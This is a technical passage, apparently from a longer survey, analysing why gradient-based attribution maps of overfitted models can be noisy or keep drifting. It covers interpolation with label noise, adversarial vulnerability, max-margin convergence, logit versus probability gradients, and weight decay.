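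The minimum-norm interpolator is $\hat{w} = X^\top a$, where $a$ solves $(ss^\top + 10\,I)\,a = y$. The weight on the useful feature is $\hat{w}_1 = s^\top a$, so the equation becomes $10a = y - \hat{w}_1 s$. Multiplying both sides by $s^\top$ and solving for $\hat{w}_1$ gives

$$\hat{w}_1 = \frac{s^\top y}{s^\top s + 10} \approx \frac{100}{110} = 0.91$$

Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, would give the useful feature this same weight if it were fitted to that feature alone with a penalty of 10. The irrelevant features have the same effect as this penalty. Across training samples, $\hat{w}_1$ varies with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

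The weights on the irrelevant features are $v = U^\top a$, and their squares add up to

$$\|v\|^2 = a^\top UU^\top a \approx 10\,\|a\|^2 = \frac{\|y - \hat{w}_1 s\|^2}{10} \approx \frac{100}{10} = 10$$

The numerator is the part of the labels that the useful feature doesn't explain. Nearly all of it is label noise, so its 100 squared entries sum to about 100. The useful feature contributes 0.83 to the squared gradient. A typical irrelevant weight is only 0.03, but the 10,000 irrelevant features together contribute 9.98, which is 92% of the total.

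The excess risk, or excess test error, is nevertheless small:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\hat{w}_1)^2\big] + 0.001\,\mathbb{E}\|v\|^2 \approx 0.0165 + 0.0100 = 0.0265$$

Half of the first term comes from $\hat{w}_1$ shrinking towards zero and half from its variation between training samples. The model's squared error on noisy test labels is about 1.03, and no model could get below 1. The effective-rank formula of Bartlett and colleagues agrees reasonably well, giving a noise term of $1/100 + 100/10{,}000 = 0.02$, ignoring constant factors.

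The test error and the gradient differ so much because the test error multiplies the squared weights on the irrelevant features by those features' variance, 0.001, and the gradient does not. The map is still faithful, since these are the weights the model uses, but it is a poor guide to what produced the labels.

Label noise causes most of the problem. In the same calculation without label noise, irrelevant features account for 9% of the squared gradient instead of 92%. With a noise variance of 0.1, they account for 56%.

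### The choice of measure

The useful feature's weight is about seven times the largest irrelevant weight, so it ranks first in practically every training sample. Someone who only wants to know which feature matters most would get the right answer. Other measures give very different impressions of the same model:

| | Input gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked feature | The useful one | The useful one, for about 99% of inputs |
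| Share of squared scores on the useful feature | 8% | 99% |
| Share of absolute scores on the useful feature | 0.4% | 10% |
| Cosine similarity between two training samples | 0.08 | 0.99 if the useful feature equals 1 |
| Spearman correlation between two training samples | About 0 | About 0 |

The last two rows compare models fitted to separate samples of 100 examples. The models give the useful feature similar weights, but their weights on the irrelevant features come from different noise and are unrelated. The expected inner product of the two gradients is therefore about $0.91^2 = 0.83$, and dividing by the squared length of 10.8 gives 0.08. The gradients' top-1 overlap is 1 and their top-100 overlap is about 0.01, because the lists share almost nothing besides the useful feature.

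Gradient times input looks bad by absolute scores and excellent by squared scores. On an average input, the absolute contributions of the irrelevant features add up to 6.4, compared with 0.7 for the useful feature, so they make up about 90% of the absolute total. But their signs are random, so they mostly cancel and change the prediction by only about 0.1. Squaring increases the weight of the one large contribution relative to the thousands of tiny ones. The cosine similarity of 0.99 falls to about 0.45 when the useful feature equals 0.1, because the model then has little signal to attribute.

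The 92% also depends on the units of the features. If we measure each irrelevant feature in standard deviations without changing the fitted model, its weight shrinks by a factor of 32, and the useful feature accounts for 99% of the squared gradient. But if we rescaled every feature to variance 1 before training, the interpolator would give the useful feature a weight of 0.01 and predict no better than always guessing zero.

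In this setting, a ranking of the top few features is much more reliable than a heat map of the whole gradient, which would show thousands of faint scores that a new training sample wouldn't reproduce. Calling a map "stable" or "noisy" also means little without giving the attribution method, the similarity measure and the scaling of the inputs.

### The same example during training

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Applied to half the summed squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - Xw\|^2$, it changes the weights at the rate $X^\top(y - Xw)$. The training residual $r = y - Xw$ then follows $dr/dt = -XX^\top r$. The matrix $XX^\top$ multiplies the direction of $s$ by about 110 and every perpendicular direction by about 10, so the residual shrinks as $e^{-110t}$ along $s$ and as $e^{-10t}$ elsewhere. Starting from zero weights, the average course is

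$$\hat{w}_1(t) \approx 0.91\,(1 - e^{-110t})$$

$$\|v(t)\|^2 \approx 0.08\,(1 - e^{-110t})^2 + 9.9\,(1 - e^{-10t})^2$$

Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, give the corresponding formula for kernel regression in general. They minimise the mean error instead of half the sum, so we multiply their time by $2/n$ to match the time used here.

The model learns the useful feature eleven times as fast as it fits most of the noise:

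| Time | Mean squared training error | Useful weight | Excess test error | Squared gradient on the useful feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.159 | 75% |
| 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.024 | 51% |
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.019 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.021 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.024 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.00004 | 0.91 | 0.026 | 8% |
| Convergence | 0 | 0.91 | 0.027 | 8% |

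With a step size of 0.001, time 0.03 is 30 steps and time 0.5 is 500. Between time 0.03 and convergence, total test error on noisy labels rises from 1.024 to 1.027, which would be hard to notice in practice, while the useful feature's share of the squared gradient falls from about half to 8%. Stopping training when test error is lowest does not solve the problem, because about two thirds of the squared gradient is already on irrelevant features by then.

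A drift measure based on rank correlation, such as Dhayalkar's, would also show a nearly stable map during most of the deterioration. The Spearman correlation between the map at time 0.03 and the final map is above 0.95, because the irrelevant weights keep nearly the same order as they grow. The cosine similarity is lower, at 0.85.

After time 0.5 the map barely changes, and its cosine similarity to the final map is above 0.9999. The squared loss has almost no gradient left to move the weights, whereas cross-entropy never reaches zero and can keep changing them. Retraining from zero on the same data gives the same map. Epoch-to-epoch drift and retraining variation are therefore both close to zero, even though 92% of the squared gradient is on features unrelated to the label, a problem that only a new training sample would reveal.

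### What the linear model leaves out

A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so the noise it has fitted affects every map equally, but in a nonlinear network the noise could affect the maps for only some inputs. In the attention model of Magen and colleagues, for instance, the map for a clean example could look quite good even though the model has fitted every wrong label.

The linear example also has fixed features, while a network learns its own and may learn to ignore irrelevant inputs or to rely on them more. The example's 10,000 features are independent, but neighbouring pixels in an image are strongly correlated. The example therefore proves that a model can predict well and still have a noisy map, but its 92% figure can't be used to estimate the share in an image classifier. More general results address some of these limitations, although most measure gradients or sensitivity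 to small input changes, not attribution maps.

### Fitted noise and steep functions

For minimum-norm linear regression, the pattern in the example is general. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, let an adversary move each test input by a distance of up to $\alpha$ to make the prediction as wrong as possible. In a linear model, the most effective move is along the input gradient, and it shifts the prediction by $\alpha\|\hat{w}\|$. The resulting error, the adversarial risk, therefore satisfies

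$$\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat{w}\|^2 + R \;\le\; R_{\mathrm{adv}} \;\le\; 2\left(\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat{w}\|^2 + R\right)$$

where $R$ is the ordinary excess risk. Apart from a factor of two, $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ measures the squared length of the gradient.

They proved that under the conditions for benign overfitting, $R$ tends to zero while $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ tends to infinity, provided the noise variance is much larger than the total variance of the unimportant directions divided by $n$. In the example, that threshold is $10/100 = 0.1$ and the noise variance is ten times as large, so $\|v\|^2$ comes to about 10. The fitted weight vector has length 3.3, compared with 1 for the true one, so an adversary who moves the input by 0.5 can shift the prediction by 1.6, compared with 0.5 for the true function. Without label noise, the interpolator is a projection of the true weights and can't be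 longer than they are, so the extra length comes from fitting the noise.

Regularisation can reduce the noise in the attribution map, but it can also increase test error. In the example, adding a ridge penalty of $20\|w\|^2$ to the summed squared error cuts the irrelevant part of the squared gradient from 10 to 1.2, but raises the excess test error from 0.027 to 0.060. Irrelevant features still account for 66% of the squared gradient, about the same share as when training stops at time 0.05, where the excess error was only 0.019. Hao and Zhang show that for some data no ridge penalty makes both risks small. Their result requires that neither the feature variances nor the true weights decline too quickly, so it doesn't apply to an example with a single useful feature.

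The paper extends its main result to two-layer networks in the regime where training hardly moves the weights and the network behaves like a linear model. This goes somewhat beyond linear functions of the input but still excludes feature learning.

### Errors in the function and errors in its gradient

Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, compare the two kinds of error directly. A random-feature model is a two-layer network that keeps its random first-layer weights $\theta_l$ and learns only the output weights $w_l$. Its output and input gradient are

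$$f(x) = \sum_l w_l\,\sigma(\theta_l^\top x), \qquad \nabla f(x) = \sum_l w_l\,\sigma'(\theta_l^\top x)\,\theta_l$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. The true function varies along only one direction of the input, so its gradient always lies along that direction. Fisher and colleagues worked out the expected errors for large models in which the numbers of inputs, training examples and hidden units grow in proportion. Their derivation uses partly non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, but its predictions closely match simulations.

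They varied the standard deviation of the label noise from 0 to 1 and used almost no regularisation. Under ordinary training, function error and gradient error both showed double descent, and when the noise was not too strong, the widest models had the lowest function error. But as the noise increased, gradient error rose for models of every width, including small ones. They attribute this to the network failing to learn the average gradient. This is good evidence that label noise damages gradients even when a model overfits benignly.

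The separation between function error and gradient error is weaker here than in the linear example. Function error also rose with the noise at any model size, and gradient error also showed benign overfitting, falling again as models grew past the interpolation threshold. Fisher and colleagues measured the gradient along a random direction, so their result describes the gradient's overall accuracy, not which features it would rank highest. In the limit they study, a random-feature model learns only the linear part of the true function.

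An obvious remedy is Sobolev training, which trains the model on correct gradients as well as correct outputs. In the noise experiment, this stopped the gradient error from rising, but it did not always produce better gradients. Each observed gradient component counts as additional data to fit, so with one component per example the interpolation threshold moves from $p = n$ to $p = 2n$, where $p$ is the number of hidden units. With weak regularisation, models near the new threshold predicted gradients worse than models trained without gradient data. For some target functions, ordinary training was better even in very wide models. Sobolev training also requires measurements of the true gradient, which are often available from scientific simulations but not from labelled photographs.

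### Narrow spikes in fixed dimension

Karhadkar and colleagues prove that smooth interpolators cannot overfit benignly in a fixed input dimension $d$, but their theorem requires an exact fit. Haas and colleagues prove a similar result for kernel methods without that requirement. They show that overfitting is harmful if the training error is below the noise variance by any fixed proportion and the model is not much rougher than the smoothest interpolator. They measure roughness by a norm that includes derivatives of order higher than $d/2$.

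Gradient flow on kernel regression never produces a rougher function than the smoothest one that fits the training data exactly. Stopping shortly before an exact fit therefore does not help once the model has fitted a fixed proportion of the noise. Haas and colleagues prove related results for the kernels that describe infinitely wide ReLU networks.

Adding a narrow spike to an ordinary smooth kernel makes benign overfitting possible. The fitted function is then close to a well-regularised smooth fit plus a thin spike at each training point, and these spikes fit the noise. With suitably narrow spikes, the excess risk tends to zero even in low dimensions.

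They built the same idea into a neural network by changing its activation function from $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ to

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \sqrt{\gamma}\,\sin\!\left(\sqrt{2/\gamma}\;x + \pi/4\right)$$

with $\gamma = 1/5000$. They trained two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points from a circle. The ordinary ReLU network overfitted harmfully, while the modified one interpolated the noise and had nearly optimal test error.

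The added wave is only 0.014 high, but its steepest slope is its height times its frequency, $\sqrt{\gamma}\cdot\sqrt{2/\gamma} = \sqrt{2}$. That exceeds the ReLU's own slope of 1, and it stays the same however small $\gamma$ becomes. So a change that barely alters the activation's value can dominate its derivative, and input gradients are computed from such derivatives. Haas and colleagues did not compute attribution maps, but they found that putting the learned weights into a plain ReLU network removes the spikes and recovers the smooth part of the function. The gradient of that smooth part should explain the general pattern much better.

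A model can have large derivatives in some places, though, without having a noisy map at every input. In $d$ dimensions, a spike of height 1 and width $\delta$ has a slope of about $1/\delta$ but covers a volume of about $\delta^d$, so it contributes about $\delta^{d-2}$ to the average squared gradient. If $d$ is 3 or more, this contribution vanishes as the spike narrows. The theorem is compatible with this because it concerns higher derivatives. A model with extremely thin spikes could therefore have clean gradients at almost every test input and useless ones close to its training points. In the linear example, by contrast, the fitted noise affects the gradient at every input. Measurements are needed to tell which case better describes a trained image network.

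### Adversarial vulnerability in trained networks

Measurements on trained networks mostly use adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that cause a wrong prediction. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) tested whether fitting label noise makes networks more vulnerable to such examples. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to two MNIST images, one of a 0 and one of a 1. They then flipped some of the labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers.

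When the pixel noise was weak, the examples of each class were too similar for the network to memorise individual labels. Training error stayed high, while test error and adversarial error stayed low. With strong pixel noise, the network could tell the examples apart and fitted every label. At a pixel-noise variance of 1, test error remained close to zero over a range of label-noise levels at which adversarial error jumped. In a convolutional network trained on the full MNIST dataset, adversarial error also rose much faster than test error as the proportion of randomised labels increased.

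The timing resembles that in the linear example. By iteration 20, the network in the two-image experiment had learned the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones. It had far fewer adversarial examples then than at iteration 160, when it had fitted the noise completely. In the network's last hidden layer, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples. To fit an image of a 0 labelled "1", the network must output "1" for that image, and an adversary can then move a nearby correct 0 towards it.

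Their theorem applies when a limited number of small balls contains much of the data, and each ball has enough data and only one true class. With enough training examples, every ball is likely to contain a mislabelled example. Any classifier that fits all the labels is then vulnerable throughout the balls.

This evidence is indirect for attribution maps. Adversarial vulnerability shows that the model misclassifies some nearby input, but not that the gradient at the original input points to irrelevant features. Sanyal and colleagues describe a classifier that outputs the wrong label at each mislabelled training point and is right everywhere else. The theorem applies to it, so an adversary can fool it near any of those points. But away from them it is identical to the true classifier, so a map computed there would show no trace of the noise.

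Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the restrictive assumptions about the balls, but by their rough estimate, their guarantee would need more than $10^{784}$ training examples to explain an effect already visible with 50,000 MNIST images. A better proof could not remove this requirement in general, because they also proved that for some simple data, some classifiers fit all the noisy labels and remain robust even when the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension. Fitting the noise is therefore not enough to explain why real networks are vulnerable, and the kind of solution that training favours must matter too.

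In their experiments, human labelling mistakes reduced robustness less than uniformly random errors at the same rate. A plausible reason is that people mostly mislabel ambiguous images, where the network has to change its function less to fit the wrong label. Experiments with randomly flipped labels may therefore overstate the harm from ordinary labelling mistakes.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs, can reduce the damage from fitting wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues randomised the labels of 15% of the MNIST training images. An ordinary network fitted every training label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were randomised. But 9,000 of the 60,000 labels were randomised, so it still fitted most of them. Adversarial training also often fails to fit unusual but correctly labelled images, which lowers test accuracy.

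A benignly overfitted model can be robust to adversarial perturbations. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still have nearly optimal ordinary and adversarial risk, as long as the perturbations are moderate. Hao and Zhang note that this result requires a low level of label noise.

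### Sensitivity to a single training example

A map that contains fitted noise depends on which examples were in the training set. In *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, Katende (2026) asks how much a trained model changes when one of its $n$ training examples is replaced. Classical theory shows that if no replacement can change the loss much at any input, the model's training and test errors must be similar. Katende argues that the converse fails because some interpolating models have small excess risk even though their predictions change by at least a fixed amount at some input when one example is replaced.

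In the linear example, an interpolator predicts the noisy label $y_i$ exactly at training input $i$. Replacing that example with a new one moves the prediction at the old input back to about $\hat{w}_1 s_i$, a shift roughly the size of the old label noise, about 1. On a typical new input, the prediction changes by only about 0.02. Test error averages over typical inputs, so the replacement barely affects it, but a stability measure based on the worst-case input captures the larger shift.

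Katende's proof is short and takes the necessary regression problems from Bartlett and colleagues without working one out in detail. The paper's experiments do not test the proof's result. They use linear regression with 256 examples, 512 features and a noise variance of 0.0625. Under ordinary gradient descent, replacing a random example changed predictions by only about 0.0001, but the final training error was 0.065, so the model had not fitted the noise. The run with the Adam optimiser fitted the training data, but its test error was 0.22, more than three times the noise variance, so its overfitting was not benign.

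Replacing one training example barely changes the attribution map in the linear example. Each training example contributes about 1% of the squared gradient, so the maps before and after have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Replacing 50 of the 100 examples lowers the similarity to 0.54, and replacing all of them lowers it to the 0.08 found earlier. A test that removes one example at a time would therefore make this map look highly reproducible. Training on separate halves of a dataset, or on repeated random subsets, is a much better way to measure how much of a map depends on the particular sample.

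## What happens to gradients after the training loss reaches zero

An attribution map can stop changing only because the parameters have almost stopped moving. In the linear example with squared loss, the map stopped changing with 92% of its squared gradient on irrelevant features. Networks show similar plateaus. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that average weights drift mostly in the first iterations of training, because gradients are already small by the time the predictions match the labels.

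Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so a classifier's weights keep changing after it has fitted every label. The change per epoch soon becomes tiny, but over many epochs these changes can noticeably alter the attribution map.

### The slow approach to the maximum margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the weights go in logistic regression, which is a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y_n = \pm 1$, and some weight vector $w$ classifies every training example correctly. The margin of an example is $y_n w^\top x_n$, which is positive when the classification is correct. Scaling up such a $w$ raises every margin and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. After $t$ steps of gradient descent they are

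$$w(t) = \hat{w}\ln t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the maximum-margin vector, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its decision boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset.

Once the margins are large, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $e^{-\text{margin}}$. The examples with the smallest margins, called support vectors, therefore dominate the gradient, and the weight vector gradually aligns with a weighted sum of them. The margins grow logarithmically because a quantity $g$ that grows at the rate $e^{-g}$ is roughly $\ln t$ after time $t$.

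The limiting direction doesn't depend on the starting weights or the step size, provided the steps are small enough. Retraining from a different start would eventually give the same normalised map, which squared loss does not guarantee. But the limit depends on the labels, including the wrong ones. Mislabelled examples are hard to fit, so they are likely to be among the support vectors that determine the limit.

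The weight direction $w/\|w\|$ converges slowly because $\hat{w}\ln t$ takes a long time to become large relative to $\rho(t)$. The training loss falls like $1/t$, while the distance between $w/\|w\|$ and its limit shrinks only like $1/\ln t$.

### What a comparison of consecutive epochs can hide

The input gradient of a linear classifier's logit is $w$ itself, so its normalised map also converges at the rate $1/\ln t$. With constants dropped and $t$ counted in epochs, the distances are:

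| Epoch $t$ | Change over the next epoch | Change by epoch $2t$ | Change still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.028 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.013 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.008 | 0.11 |

At epoch 100, the remaining change is more than 450 times the change over the next epoch. The remaining change halves by epoch 10,000 and halves again by epoch 100 million.

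Cosine similarity makes the drift even harder to see. Two maps of length 1 at distance $d$ have a cosine similarity of $1 - d^2/2$. The map at epoch 100 has a similarity of 0.9999999 to the next epoch's map, but 0.976 to the final map. Dhayalkar's drift measure also compares successive epochs, so a low value may mean only that the map is moving slowly. Comparing epochs 100 and 200 would show about 60 times as much movement as comparing epochs 100 and 101.

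The size of the drift depends on the data, but multiplying all the distances by a constant doesn't change their ratios. Counting individual gradient steps makes the contrast stronger. With 500 steps per epoch, the change remaining at epoch 100 is over 1,000 times the next epoch's change.

A decaying learning rate can stop the drift. Suppose the learning rate halves at every epoch after epoch 100. All later epochs together amount to one epoch at the old rate, because $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 1$. The map moves by another 0.0005 and stops, about 0.2 short of its limit. Common schedules are less extreme but also slow the drift. Papyan and colleagues trained most of their networks for 350 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten after one third and two thirds of training. Each cut would make this kind of drift about ten times slower, regardless of the quality of the maps.

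Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) show in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks can improve the convergence rate from $1/\ln t$ to $\ln t/\sqrt{t}$ for linear models with an exponential loss. Ignoring constants, the distance from the limit after a million steps would be 0.014, compared with 0.072 for a fixed step size.

The choice of optimiser can change the direction the weights converge to. In a two-feature example, Soudry and colleagues trained a model with the Adam optimiser for two million epochs. The model fitted all the training data, but its weights did not converge to the maximum-margin direction.

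### Late changes in neural networks

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate:

| Epoch | Norm of the last layer's weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

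The weights kept growing after the network had almost fitted the data, and validation loss rose while validation error fell slightly. The linear theory predicts this combination, because the network becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes as the weights grow. The experiment did not include attribution maps.

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the margin result to networks in which multiplying all parameters by $c > 0$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. Dividing the smallest margin by $\|\theta\|^L$, where $\theta$ holds all the parameters, gives a normalised margin that doesn't grow merely because the weights do. Once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. Any direction the parameters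 approach satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, though it may not maximise the margin.

In their MNIST experiment with a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs and still growing slowly. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs, so the network trained at a constant rate was still far from the margin attainable on this task.

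Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the parameters settle on a single direction for a broad class of homogeneous networks, under gradient flow with two classes and a low enough initial loss. They say this matters partly for attribution maps, which could otherwise keep changing however long training ran. They also trained a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units on a simple synthetic dataset. The network's prediction surface changed visibly between the moment it first classified every example correctly and the end of a much longer run.

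In a homogeneous network, scaling the parameters also scales the input gradient, so the normalised map depends only on the parameters' direction. If that direction converges, the map should normally converge too. ReLU networks can be an exception because their input gradients jump when a unit switches on or off. If a unit's input tends to exactly zero for some image, that image's map could keep jumping. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it excludes networks with biases or skip connections. However, Ji and Telgarsky found that the normalised margins also settled in a standard DenseNet, which has both.

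### Probability gradients and logit gradients

Late in training, an analyst can get very different impressions of the same network by differentiating its probabilities or its logits. With two classes, let $m = z_1 - z_2$ be the difference between the logits. The softmax probability of class 1 is $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_x p = \frac{e^{-m}}{(1+e^{-m})^2}\,\nabla_x m = p(1-p)\,\nabla_x m$$

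The factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident. The logit gradient need not shrink, and it grows if training merely scales up the logits. The table follows one input in that case, with its logit gradient set to 1 at $p = 0.9$:

| | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference $m$ | 2.2 | 9.2 |
| Factor $p(1-p)$ | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| Length of the gradient of $m$ | 1 | 4.2 |
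| Length of the gradient of $p$ | 0.09 | 0.0004 |

The logit map has become four times as strong and the probability map has shrunk to less than 1/200 of its earlier strength, but both have the same pattern of scores. Normalising each map to length 1 removes the difference in scale. Cosine similarity, Spearman correlation and top-k overlap also ignore overall scale.

Without normalisation, attributions can look stable only because the probabilities have saturated. At $p = 0.9999$, two probability maps could highlight completely different features and still be only about 0.0006 apart, because both are so faint. Saturation can also skew a plain average over the probe set towards the inputs the model is least sure about. If all inputs have equally large logit gradients, one with $p = 0.9$ counts 900 times as much as one with $p = 0.9999$, and rescaling the average afterwards doesn't change this.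 *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* rescales each class average by its largest score, but avoids this weighting because it uses logit gradients.

Normalisation can't recover an attribution map whose values have all rounded to zero. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid output rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds about 17, so the computed gradient is zero for every feature. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand derive the general softmax formula and use logits in their retraining experiments because probability gradients vanish.

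With more than two classes, normalisation no longer makes the two kinds of map identical. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves for Grad-CAM that, before negative values are set to zero, the map for a probability combines differences between the maps for logits. The same formula holds for input gradients:

$$\nabla_x p_c = p_c \sum_{k \ne c} p_k\,(\nabla_x z_c - \nabla_x z_k)$$

The weights $p_k$ change as confidence rises. Suppose the predicted class has probability 0.9 and its two rivals have 0.06 and 0.04. The rivals' shares of the sum are then 60% and 40%, and tripling every logit changes them to 77% and 23%. The normalised probability map therefore moves towards a contrast with the strongest rival, even though every logit map keeps its shape.

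Logit gradients have a different weakness, which Lerma and Lucas (2023) describe in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* Adding the same function of the input to every logit changes no probability but can completely change the logit maps. Two training runs could thus produce models with identical predictions and different maps. Ordinary gradient descent does not prevent this in the output layer, because its updates to the output weights sum to zero over the classes. The sum of those weights therefore stays at its random initial value unless something else, such as weight decay, changes it.

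Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but they suggest logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM. They also propose the logarithm of the probability. With two classes, its gradient is $(1-p)\nabla_x m$, which still vanishes as $p$ approaches 1. The gradient of the logit difference $z_c - z_k$ avoids both problems, as long as the analyst uses the same rival class $k$ at every checkpoint.

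Integrated gradients is less affected by saturation because the probability still changes along the path from the baseline, even when the final prediction is confident. However, most of that change occurs where the model is uncertain, and this part of the path gets shorter as the logits grow. A coarse numerical approximation can then miss much of the change.

### Noise that moves the parameters at near-zero loss

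The zero-loss solutions of a network with $D$ parameters and $n$ training examples typically form a surface of $D - n$ dimensions. Models on this surface give the same outputs on the training data, but they can have different input gradients. Anything that moves the parameters along the surface can therefore change the attribution maps without a lasting change in the loss.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, showed that label noise can do this. They used squared loss and added fresh random noise to the labels at every training step. Near the surface, training then behaves as if it were also minimising

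$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\|^2$$

which measures how sensitive the model's training predictions are to its parameters.

The model $f(x) = u_1^2 x_1 + u_2^2 x_2$, trained on the single example $x = (2, 1)$ with label 1, illustrates the effect on an attribution map. The map is the input gradient $(u_1^2, u_2^2)$, and the model fits the example whenever $2u_1^2 + u_2^2 = 1$. Both $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ and $(0, 1)$ are therefore possible maps at zero loss. Noisy training minimises $16u_1^2 + 4u_2^2$, which is 6.7 for the first map and 4 for the second. Training with fresh label noise would slowly move all the attribution to feature 2, while the prediction for the training example stayed close to 1.

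*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) explains how noise that averages to zero can move the parameters steadily. Each noisy step knocks the parameters off the surface, and the loss gradient pulls them back. Because the surface and the loss around it are curved, these excursions don't cancel exactly, and the parameters drift slowly along the surface. The drift per step is proportional to the square of the learning rate $\eta$, so it takes about $1/\eta^2$ steps to matter. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and a million at 0.001. Reducing the learning rate can therefore hide this drift even more than it hides the approach to the maximum margin.

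Moving along the surface can improve the model, so late drift in an attribution map is not always a sign of deterioration. Blanc and colleagues fitted two-layer ReLU networks to 12 points in one dimension, where the slope of the fitted curve is the input gradient. Five random starts without label noise gave five visibly different curves, while ten starts with noise gave much simpler and more similar ones. In one pair of runs, the curve was about 5.2 long without noise, while with noise it shortened to about 4.3 well after the training loss had become small.

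This mechanism depends on noise that continues after the model has fitted the data. Under squared loss, wrong labels that stay the same throughout training don't provide it, because once the model has interpolated them, every example's gradient is zero, and so is every minibatch's. Data augmentation, dropout and contradictory labels for the same input can all keep minibatch gradients noisy. Cross-entropy also leaves some minibatch noise, but this noise fades as the loss falls.

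*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a related problem in fast adversarial training, where a network can suddenly lose its robustness to attacks. Gradient noise makes the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss, and almost nothing pulls them back. The model can therefore change at inputs the loss doesn't cover while the training loss still looks normal.

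However, changes inside a network need not alter its input attributions. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour settled during training while the neurons responsible for it kept changing. In such a model, an explanation based on particular neurons would become outdated, but an attribution map over the input tokens could stay the same.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, even when the training loss has almost no gradient left. In the earlier example of duplicated features, where $x_2 = x_1$ and the label is $2x_1$, gradient descent from $(0.6, 0)$ reaches $(1.3, 0.7)$. The data determine only the sum of the two weights, so their difference of 0.6 is left over from the starting point, and weight decay slowly removes it.

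Papyan and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 on most datasets. At that weight decay, with a learning rate of 0.1, no momentum and 391 steps per epoch, the difference between the map's two values would halve about every 35 epochs. The map would change from $(1.3, 0.7)$ to about $(1.15, 0.85)$ with hardly any change in the training loss. After a tenfold cut in the learning rate, the same change would take about 350 epochs.

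For a classifier, weight decay also stops the weights from growing without limit. Linear logistic regression then has a single optimum with finite weights, and gradient descent with small steps approaches it exponentially instead of at the rate $1/\ln t$. Soudry and colleagues note that a fixed penalty generally leads to a different direction from the maximum margin. The drift table above therefore applies to training without weight decay, and a network trained with weight decay may settle much sooner. In deeper networks, weight decay also contributes to grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training data.

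### Neural collapse and Grad-CAM

Papyan and colleagues found that the last layer of a classifier becomes strikingly regular after the training error reaches zero. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on seven image datasets and measured the features that enter the final linear layer. Four changes, which they call neural collapse, occur together:

- Training images of the same class come to have almost identical features.
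- The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart. With ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96 degrees.
- The output weights of each class line up with its average.
- The classifier comes to choose the class whose average is nearest.

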